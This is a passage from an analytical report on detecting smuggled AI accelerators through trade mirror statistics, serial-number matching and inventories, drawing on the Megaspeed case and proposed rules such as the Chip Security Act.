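Customs figures are in dollars, so the estimates of smuggled chips must be converted from chip counts to dollars. In the Supermicro case, about 80,000 chips cost $2.5 billion, or roughly $31,000 each including the server. At that price, the estimated 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 were worth about $8.8 billion. The 90 percent interval for that year, 110,000 to 751,000 chips, is about $3.4 billion to $23.5 billion.

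The price is uncertain too. In other large cases on Epoch AI's list, it works out to $25,000 to $34,000 per chip, which would put the median at $7.0 billion to $9.5 billion. In China, chips can also sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If importers there declared the resale price, the same chips could add as much as $17.5 billion to China's import figures.

By comparison, the OECD found a $10.2 billion gap in semiconductor trade between the United States and Mexico in 2024, which the rules for recording origin and destination largely explain. An ordinary gap between two neighbours can therefore exceed the central estimate for a year of smuggling to China. The two figures are comparable only in size, because the Mexican one covers all kinds of semiconductors, whereas most accelerators are shipped on boards or in servers, under other codes.

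Smuggling would also be harder to see if it were spread over more routes. The $8.8 billion averages about $730 million a month. If all of it disappeared from one route that carries $1.87 billion a month, 39 percent of the recorded exports would be missing, which an analyst could hardly overlook. Spread evenly over ten routes of that size, the loss would be about 4 percent of each.

### A test for one corridor

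The $1.87 billion is the value of Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Suppose that 5 percent of these goods never reached Malaysian customs. The loss would be $94 million, or about 3,000 chips in 375 servers. (Servers that a buyer imported lawfully and then sent to China would leave no gap here.)

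An analyst can apply the same test as a fuel factory and investigate a gap that exceeds two standard deviations. The standard deviation here describes how much the gap varies from month to month after the analyst has subtracted freight, known re-exports and the corridor's usual gap. For a loss of $94 million to reach the limit, it can't exceed $47 million:

| Chance of detecting the $94 million loss | Largest standard deviation | Share of the monthly trade |
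|---|---|---|
| 50% | $47 million | 2.5% |
| 95% | $26 million | 1.4% |

No published study seems to report this standard deviation for AI servers, but other trade figures suggest it is higher than 2.5 percent. In the study of 15 Asia-Pacific economies discussed earlier, the two countries' figures differed by more than 20 percent in 78 of 210 pairs in 2019. If the differences followed a normal distribution around zero, their standard deviation would be about 22 percent, nine times the limit. These figures were uncorrected and covered all goods, though. Part of each difference also probably stays the same from year to year, so an analyst could subtract it.

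Correcting the trade figures helps, but not enough to make diversion stand out. After Hammer, Jones and Wang adjusted for freight and for trade through Hong Kong, gaps of 10 to 12 percent remained in American exports of machinery and electrical machinery to China. Such a gap would hide the diversion completely if it varied between 5 and 15 percent, but not if it stayed at exactly 10 percent.

For the Taiwan–Malaysia corridor itself, the size of the timing error can be estimated from the exports alone. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives Taiwanese figures for the first four months of the year, from a slightly different series in which March comes to $1.96 billion. With three days between departure and customs clearance, the timing formula given earlier produces these gaps even if every server arrives:

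| Month in 2025 | Taiwan's exports | Gap from timing alone | Share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $1,120 million | | |
| February | $627 million | −$49 million | −7.9% |
| March | $1,960 million | +$133 million | +6.8% |
| April | $2,740 million | +$78 million | +2.8% |

In March, the timing gap alone is larger than the $94 million loss. The standard deviation of the three percentages is about 7.6 percent, three times the limit. This is a crude estimate from three months of unusually fast change. An analyst who knew the delivery times could remove much of the error, but these orders are large and irregular, so the real timing gaps could be bigger than the formula predicts.

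Individual smuggling cases usually involve much less than $94 million. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers, described in the shipping papers as electronic components, in the free zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport (The Straits Times, *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*). The servers were worth 49.5 million ringgit, or roughly 12 million US dollars. Officials linked at least five cases, worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, to the same network. If all five had occurred in one month, they would have amounted to little more than 1 percent of the trade in the example.

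### Six hundred tests a year

An investigator who doesn't know which route smugglers use has to watch many of them. Checking 50 pairs of countries every month means 600 tests a year. Even if nobody diverts anything and the noise follows a normal distribution, about 4.55 percent of the gaps will be more than two standard deviations from the mean, which produces about 27 false alarms a year.

Ignoring negative gaps would halve the number, but it would also miss chips that leave a country undeclared and that an importer in China then declares. The investigator could instead raise the limit to three standard deviations. How much this helps depends on whether the noise is as regular as the test assumes:

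| Noise in the monthly gaps | False alarms beyond two standard deviations | False alarms beyond three |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 27 | 2 |
| Same standard deviation, but more extreme values | 24 | 8 |
| Normal distribution, but 1.5 times as variable as estimated | 109 | 27 |

(The second row uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional very large errors.)

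Trade data probably has both problems. One late delivery of a few hundred servers can produce an extreme gap. If the analyst estimates the standard deviation from 12 monthly gaps, the true value could easily be 1.5 times the estimate. Even if the noise is normal and the months are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate. The months often aren't independent, because a distributor that moves its warehouse to Singapore changes several countries' gaps at once, for as long as the warehouse stays there. The investigator would then get a series of alarms with a single innocent cause.

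A higher limit also makes real diversion harder to find. With the limit at three standard deviations, the noise in the example corridor would have to be below about 1.7 percent of the trade for an even chance of detecting the $94 million loss.

Suppose now that three of the 50 pairs really do lose 5 percent of their trade every month, which affects 36 of the 600 tests. With a limit of two standard deviations and normal noise, the investigator could expect:

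| Standard deviation of the noise | Alarms from diversion | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of trade | 18 | 26 | 41% |
| 7.5% of trade | 3 | 26 | 12% |

In the first case, an investigator could reasonably use the alarms to decide which companies' papers to request. In the second, the investigator would miss more than nine-tenths of the affected months and spend most of their time on ordinary trade.

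### Conditions that favour the method

An investigator with a tip about one corridor can follow the total gap there over time, like a cumulative SRD, instead of running 600 tests. If 5 percent of the trade disappears every month, the loss after n months is 5n percent of a month's trade. Independent monthly noise with a standard deviation of 7.5 percent adds up to a standard deviation of only 7.5√n percent. The loss reaches two standard deviations after nine months, when about 27,000 chips are missing.

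Timing errors grow even more slowly, because a server still in transit at the end of March arrives in April. The timing gaps in the table for February to April add up to $162 million, about 3 percent of the exports in those months, whereas a steady diversion of 5 percent would have removed $266 million. Gaps caused by changes in how a country records trade accumulate as fast as diversion does, because they don't cancel from one month to the next.

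Counting items instead of dollars avoids errors from freight, exchange rates and mark-ups, and it can reveal missing servers even when someone has falsified the price. But it requires a narrow product code. TrendForce (2025) points out that Taiwan's trade administration publishes item counts only for heading 8471 as a whole, which includes both cheap laptops and AI servers.

In a category that broad, missing goods can be harder to detect from item counts than from values. Suppose the $1.87 billion consisted of 7,200 servers at $250,000 each and 100,000 notebooks at $700 each. The 375 missing servers would make up 5 percent of the value but only 0.35 percent of the items. If the two countries reported servers separately, the same 375 would be 5.2 percent of the count.

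A comparison with uncontrolled products, like the one Clark and Wong made for tariffs, can remove errors that affect the whole route, such as a port strike or a new customs system. The comparison product has noise of its own, however. If the gaps for the two products each have a standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

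When two products' gaps have the same standard deviation, subtracting one gap from the other reduces the noise only if their correlation exceeds 0.5. If that standard deviation is 5 percent, the correlation would have to be about 0.88 to bring the noise down to 2.5 percent. Storage equipment sold to the same data centres might come close to that. Consumer laptops probably wouldn't, because other companies order them at other times.

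Diversion would stand out most on a route with little lawful trade. Diverted servers going from Taiwan to Malaysia are mixed with large numbers of lawful ones. From Malaysia to China, they could make up most of the traffic, and a gap there could be far larger than the usual noise.

An analysis from September 2026, summarized on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mirror gap is minus $3.2 billion, or 84 percent of China's figure. Freight at 5 percent would explain less than $0.2 billion of it. Even if ordinary gaps had a standard deviation of 22 percent, this one would be nearly four standard deviations from zero. At $31,000 per chip, the gap equals about 100,000 chips, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the two years.

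The gap also runs in the direction we would expect if servers left Malaysia undeclared and importers in China declared them. Epoch AI rightly says only that the pattern is "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, because several other causes would leave the same gap. Malaysia may not count servers that only pass through its free zones, or may record some of them as computer parts. If China recorded the servers by country of origin, some could be Malaysian products that traders bought through Singapore or Hong Kong. Even undeclared servers may not have contained forbidden chips, because H20s were lawful for part of that time.

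Some of these explanations can be checked against published data. Sales through Singapore or Hong Kong should leave a positive gap between Malaysia and those places, and a difference in classification should leave a gap in the opposite direction under the code for parts. Figures for uncontrolled electronics on the same route can also be compared. If China also reports several times as many disk drives from Malaysia as Malaysia reports sending, the cause is probably how Malaysia records its exports. If only the figures for servers disagree, and the gap widened when the United States tightened its controls, smuggling becomes much more likely.

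## What a shipment-by-shipment comparison of chips would need

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips was in a data centre in Shanghai. Its reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese financial documents, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*. Three days later, the rack's Taiwanese builder, Gigabyte, said it had matched the numbers to its late-2025 shipment to a Malaysian customer. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* adds that Gigabyte didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

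A mirror comparison would almost certainly have missed this rack. At roughly $31,000 per chip, it was worth about $2.2 million, or 0.1 percent of Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025. Gigabyte could trace the rack because it had recorded which machine went to which customer, but it seems to have checked that record only after journalists found the machine.

### Equivalents for the features of an SRD

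Published trade totals lack the features that make an SRD useful. The system below is hypothetical and adapts the nuclear rules to chips. The last column shows who probably holds the data now:

| Feature of an SRD | Equivalent for chips | Present holder of the data |
|---|---|---|
| One identified transaction | One shipment number in everybody's records | Server maker (invoice), forwarder (waybill), customs (declaration), each with its own number |
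| A common unit | A count of accelerators, each with a serial number | Chip manufacturer and server maker, then the data centre |
| A known error | Usual rates of misread numbers, returns and replacements | Server makers and data centres, in their repair and stock records |
| A right to check again | Inspection on arrival and later | Data centre, which controls access to the machines |
| A duty to resolve | A named authority and a deadline for each unmatched number | Divided among customs, export-control agencies and police in several countries |

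IAEA transit matching fails most often because the receiver gives a batch a new name. Serial numbers would avoid this problem, because the number on each board stays the same when a buyer splits a delivery between two buildings or combines it with another.

A shipment-by-shipment comparison is difficult because no single company sees a chip's whole journey. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware noted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the smuggling happens among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's published accounts can't supply the missing information, because the company reports revenue by the customer's billing location, which may not be where the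 goods went.

Governments may know even less. In March 2025, Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States where a group of suspect servers had ended up. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore's minister didn't know whether Malaysia was the final destination. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia in November 2026 to disclose its Malaysian buyers. This suggests his ministry couldn't compile a complete list from import declarations.

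### A thousand serial numbers

Suppose a company in Taiwan ships 1,000 accelerators to a data centre in Malaysia, in 250 trays of four. It sends the serial numbers to an authority but not to the buyer. The data centre's staff scan the accelerators they receive and send the authority their own list, and 990 numbers appear on both. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

At a fuel factory, the next step would be to ask whether measurement error could explain the difference. Here the authority can skip that step, because each missing number belongs to one particular accelerator. The data centre's list also contains five numbers that the shipper never reported, and these help to explain half of the missing ten:

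| Missing numbers | What the authority finds | Record that settles it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Three of the extra numbers differ from them by one character | A second scan | Reading error, now corrected |
| 2 | The other two extra numbers are in the same trays | The server maker's repair log | Replaced before dispatch, but the maker sent the old list |
| 1 | An empty place in a tray | The return waybill and the manufacturer's receipt | Returned as faulty before the scan |
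| 4 | A whole tray is missing | None yet | Open |

The authority has now confirmed 993 of the original numbers. Two accelerators never left Taiwan, one went back, and four are missing.

Finding the missing tray takes more work. The forwarder's records should show how many crates it collected and delivered, and what they weighed. If it delivered every crate, an inspector can search the data centre's racks and storeroom. The manufacturer can check whether anyone has asked for repairs under one of the four numbers. If these checks don't locate the tray, the authority keeps the numbers on its open list, so that somebody who finds one of them in Shanghai a year later can trace it to this shipment.

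The data centre has 995 accelerators, so a simple count would show that five were missing but wouldn't identify them. If a thief had replaced the missing tray with one that held four cheap boards, the count would be only one short, but comparing serial numbers would still reveal all ten discrepancies.

These causes call for a different test than measurement error does. A factory has to tolerate some difference between two laboratories' measurements, but a serial number is either right or wrong, and someone can usually check it by reading it again. Returns and replacements are real movements missing from one of the two lists, not errors.

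Statistics could still help the authority decide which shipments to check first. If one number in 200 normally fails to match, a shipment of 1,000 will have five unmatched numbers on average. Only about 3 percent of shipments with no theft will have ten or more, so a shipment with that many deserves early attention. But if the authority ignored every shipment with fewer than ten, a thief could take a tray from most shipments without being caught.

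### Megaspeed's missing chips

The best-known comparison of chip records with chips on site concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. It began as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting. Megaspeed rents out accelerators in Southeast Asia to customers including Alibaba. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and installs them in data centres where it is a tenant.

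Bloomberg examined customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia. According to Crypto News Navigator, the records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its launch and November 2025, worth $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. Epoch AI interprets Bloomberg's reporting to mean that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported.

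American officials had become suspicious earlier. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. That September, officials who visited a Speedmatrix data centre found some chips still in their boxes and suspected that the company might send them on to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The next month they made an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed Alice Huang, who then ran the company. (She and Jensen Huang are not related, but the disclosure of their affair in November 2026 turned the case into a political scandal.)

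Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said that inspections by Nvidia and by the American and Malaysian authorities had found no evidence of violations (NDTV Profit, *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*). Malaysia's trade ministry replied that it had never cleared the company and that its visits were routine (The Business Times, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

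Nvidia's position on Megaspeed has shifted. In 2025 it said it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, although it had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia did this after some of its inspections were blocked. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports his explanation that some Megaspeed employees didn't want Nvidia's staff to examine their systems. He said Nvidia was investigating and still had no proof against Megaspeed, but this is weak evidence that no diversion occurred, because Megaspeed had limited the search.

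The sales ban may not have stopped deliveries either. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, directly or through third parties. Nvidia argues that it had the Commerce Department's permission. If the report is right, a count of Megaspeed's chips today has to include imports up to at least February 2026, three months after Bloomberg's figures end.

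### Innocent explanations for the shortfall

Some of the chips may have been waiting for installation. If Megaspeed had imported 136,000 GPUs at an even rate from the start of 2023, it would have received about 3,900 a month. If each GPU then waited four months for space and power, nearly 16,000 would be in boxes, and more if most of the purchases came late in the period. The boxes that officials saw in 2024 are as consistent with this delay as with smuggling.

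The import figure covers both Malaysia and Indonesia, so comparing it with the Malaysian sites alone would make chips in use in Indonesia seem to be missing. If Megaspeed moved a server between the two countries, both countries' import records could include it. The company may also have sold some chips, returned faulty ones or kept some at a site that nobody visited. Customs records often list servers or boards, so analysts have to estimate how many GPUs each contains and can easily get it wrong.

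Data on electric power could narrow the possibilities. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reported that Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, ended Megaspeed's contract at a Malaysian site and gave the 68.4 megawatts to another customer. At 10 kilowatts for a server with eight accelerators, that would power about 55,000 accelerators, not counting cooling. All 136,000 would need 170 megawatts. Megaspeed used other sites too, so this doesn't establish a shortage, but an investigator with all the company's leases could complete the calculation.

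### An inventory difference

The Megaspeed gap resembles material unaccounted for (MUF) more than an SRD, because Bloomberg compared several years of imports with the chips present at certain sites.

Comparing the shipper's and receiver's records for each delivery wouldn't reveal chips that leave later. The Malaysian customer could have confirmed that all 72 accelerators in the Shanghai rack had arrived, then sent the rack away the next day.

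A proper inventory would also subtract the chips that left for known reasons, and it would count every site on the same date. With invented figures, suppose staff count 100,000 of the 136,000 GPUs in Malaysian racks:

| | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Imports | 136,000 |
| Less documented returns and sales | −6,000 |
| Book inventory | 130,000 |
| Counted in Malaysian racks | 100,000 |
| Counted in Indonesia | 12,000 |
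| Counted in warehouses | 14,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 4,000 |

The shortfall drops from 36,000 to 4,000, although no chips have moved. The remaining 4,000 would still be worth about $135 million, and investigators could look for each one if they had the serial numbers.

Two inquiries may supply both halves of such an inventory. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance, and Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether any of the chips left the country. Because Megaspeed is under suspicion and is paying for the count itself, the count's value will depend on whether outsiders can check it against serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers.

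Official investigations continue, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal one. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips.

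Singapore police are investigating Megaspeed and six people to find out whether servers went from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to the companies' declarations, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The servers passed through Singapore without entering its market, so its trade statistics may not include them, but the police have the declarations.

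Nobody has shown that the Shanghai rack came from Megaspeed. Financing documents linked it to a site associated with Alice Huang, who left the company in August 2025. Gigabyte has declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

### Rules that would create better records

Several measures adopted or proposed by early December 2026 would supply parts of the missing record:

| Measure | Status | Record |
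|---|---|---|
| US Chip Security Act | Cleared for the final defence bill, but not yet law | Location or inventory of advanced chips abroad |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 | Licences, and checks on data centres' customers |
| Malaysian permit for US AI chips | In force since July 2025 | Lawful exports, re-exports and transit |
| Malaysian disclosure duty for data centres | Announced | GPU imports and power use |
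| Nvidia's tracking requirement for cloud companies | Announced on 30 November 2026 | Location of processors outside the United States |

The Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring an inventory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 3 December the act had enough support to be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for the chips it covers. These include chips sold within a foreign country, where sales leave no customs record.

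The result depends heavily on which mechanism the department chooses. One option in the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination". Others include company attestations and signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Audits that recorded serial numbers would provide a physical inventory. An attestation would add little, since Gigabyte says it had already signed anti-diversion agreements for the rack that turned up in Shanghai. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version doesn't require companies to install location tracking and can accept their existing practices.

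The Commerce Department's new rule mainly adds information about the people who use the chips. Suppliers must obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, and treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries also applies to transfers within each country, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A Malaysian company that resells its servers to another company in Malaysia may therefore need a licence, which would leave a record of the sale.

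Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, re-export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips, but importers still don't need one. The authorities have to rely on ordinary customs declarations for imports, and smugglers are unlikely to apply for the permit.

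Malaysia's planned disclosure requirement would help more. The country's trade minister said data centres will have to report their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then compare each site's GPU imports with its power use.

Taiwan has records of the outgoing shipments. Gigabyte says it obtained every export permit it needed for the rack, and customs officers in Keelung stopped 56 servers by asking for a permit. But a permit issued in Taiwan is not evidence of what arrived in Malaysia. The two governments would have to routinely exchange declarations to confirm that.

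The Megaspeed case shows that the governments involved are far from exchanging information routinely. Singapore said it had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in its 2025 investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that neither Singapore nor the United States had sent a formal request, although his trade ministry described close cooperation with both.

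### Objections and replies

Chip companies treat their customer lists as trade secrets, and a database of every delivery would show how many accelerators each customer buys. Gigabyte wouldn't name its Malaysian customer even after the rack appeared in Shanghai. An authority could keep the database from competitors by comparing the two lists itself, as the IAEA does with states' reports, and contacting a company only about its own unmatched numbers. Some of this information is already for sale. Reuters used records from the trade-data company ImportGenius to identify suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

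The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could implement the requirements. This dispute is about chips that report their own location. Matching serial numbers needs much less technology, as Gigabyte showed when it traced the Shanghai rack within three days.

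The cost would depend mostly on the number of false alarms. If a million accelerators a year crossed borders and one percent of their numbers failed to match, the authority would have 10,000 queries a year, which six people could handle at one hour each. Delays could cost the companies more. A shipment of 1,000 accelerators is worth about $31 million, so a week in a customs warehouse would cost nearly $60,000 at an interest rate of 10 percent a year. The authority could avoid most of this by releasing the shipment and following up the unmatched numbers while the other machines run.

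Forged confirmations are a more serious problem. If the buyer gets the shipper's list in advance, it can copy the numbers without unpacking the crates. Withholding the list prevents this, but it doesn't stop a buyer who scans the servers and then sends them to China. A bill that the Senate has passed might expose some of these buyers, because it would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

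Chips that move after receipt require later inspections. Inspectors don't have to check every accelerator if they choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those machines. For a site with 1,000 accelerators, the sample that gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing is:

| Accelerators missing | Number to check |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 4 | 527 |

A small sample would therefore be enough to detect diversion on the scale people suspect at Megaspeed, but not the theft of one tray.

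The inspectors must also arrive without much warning. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors come. It could also bring back diverted servers for the day, or borrow similar machines from another site. Checking serial numbers would expose the borrowed machines but not the returned servers. To catch those, inspectors would have to come back unannounced or check several sites at once.
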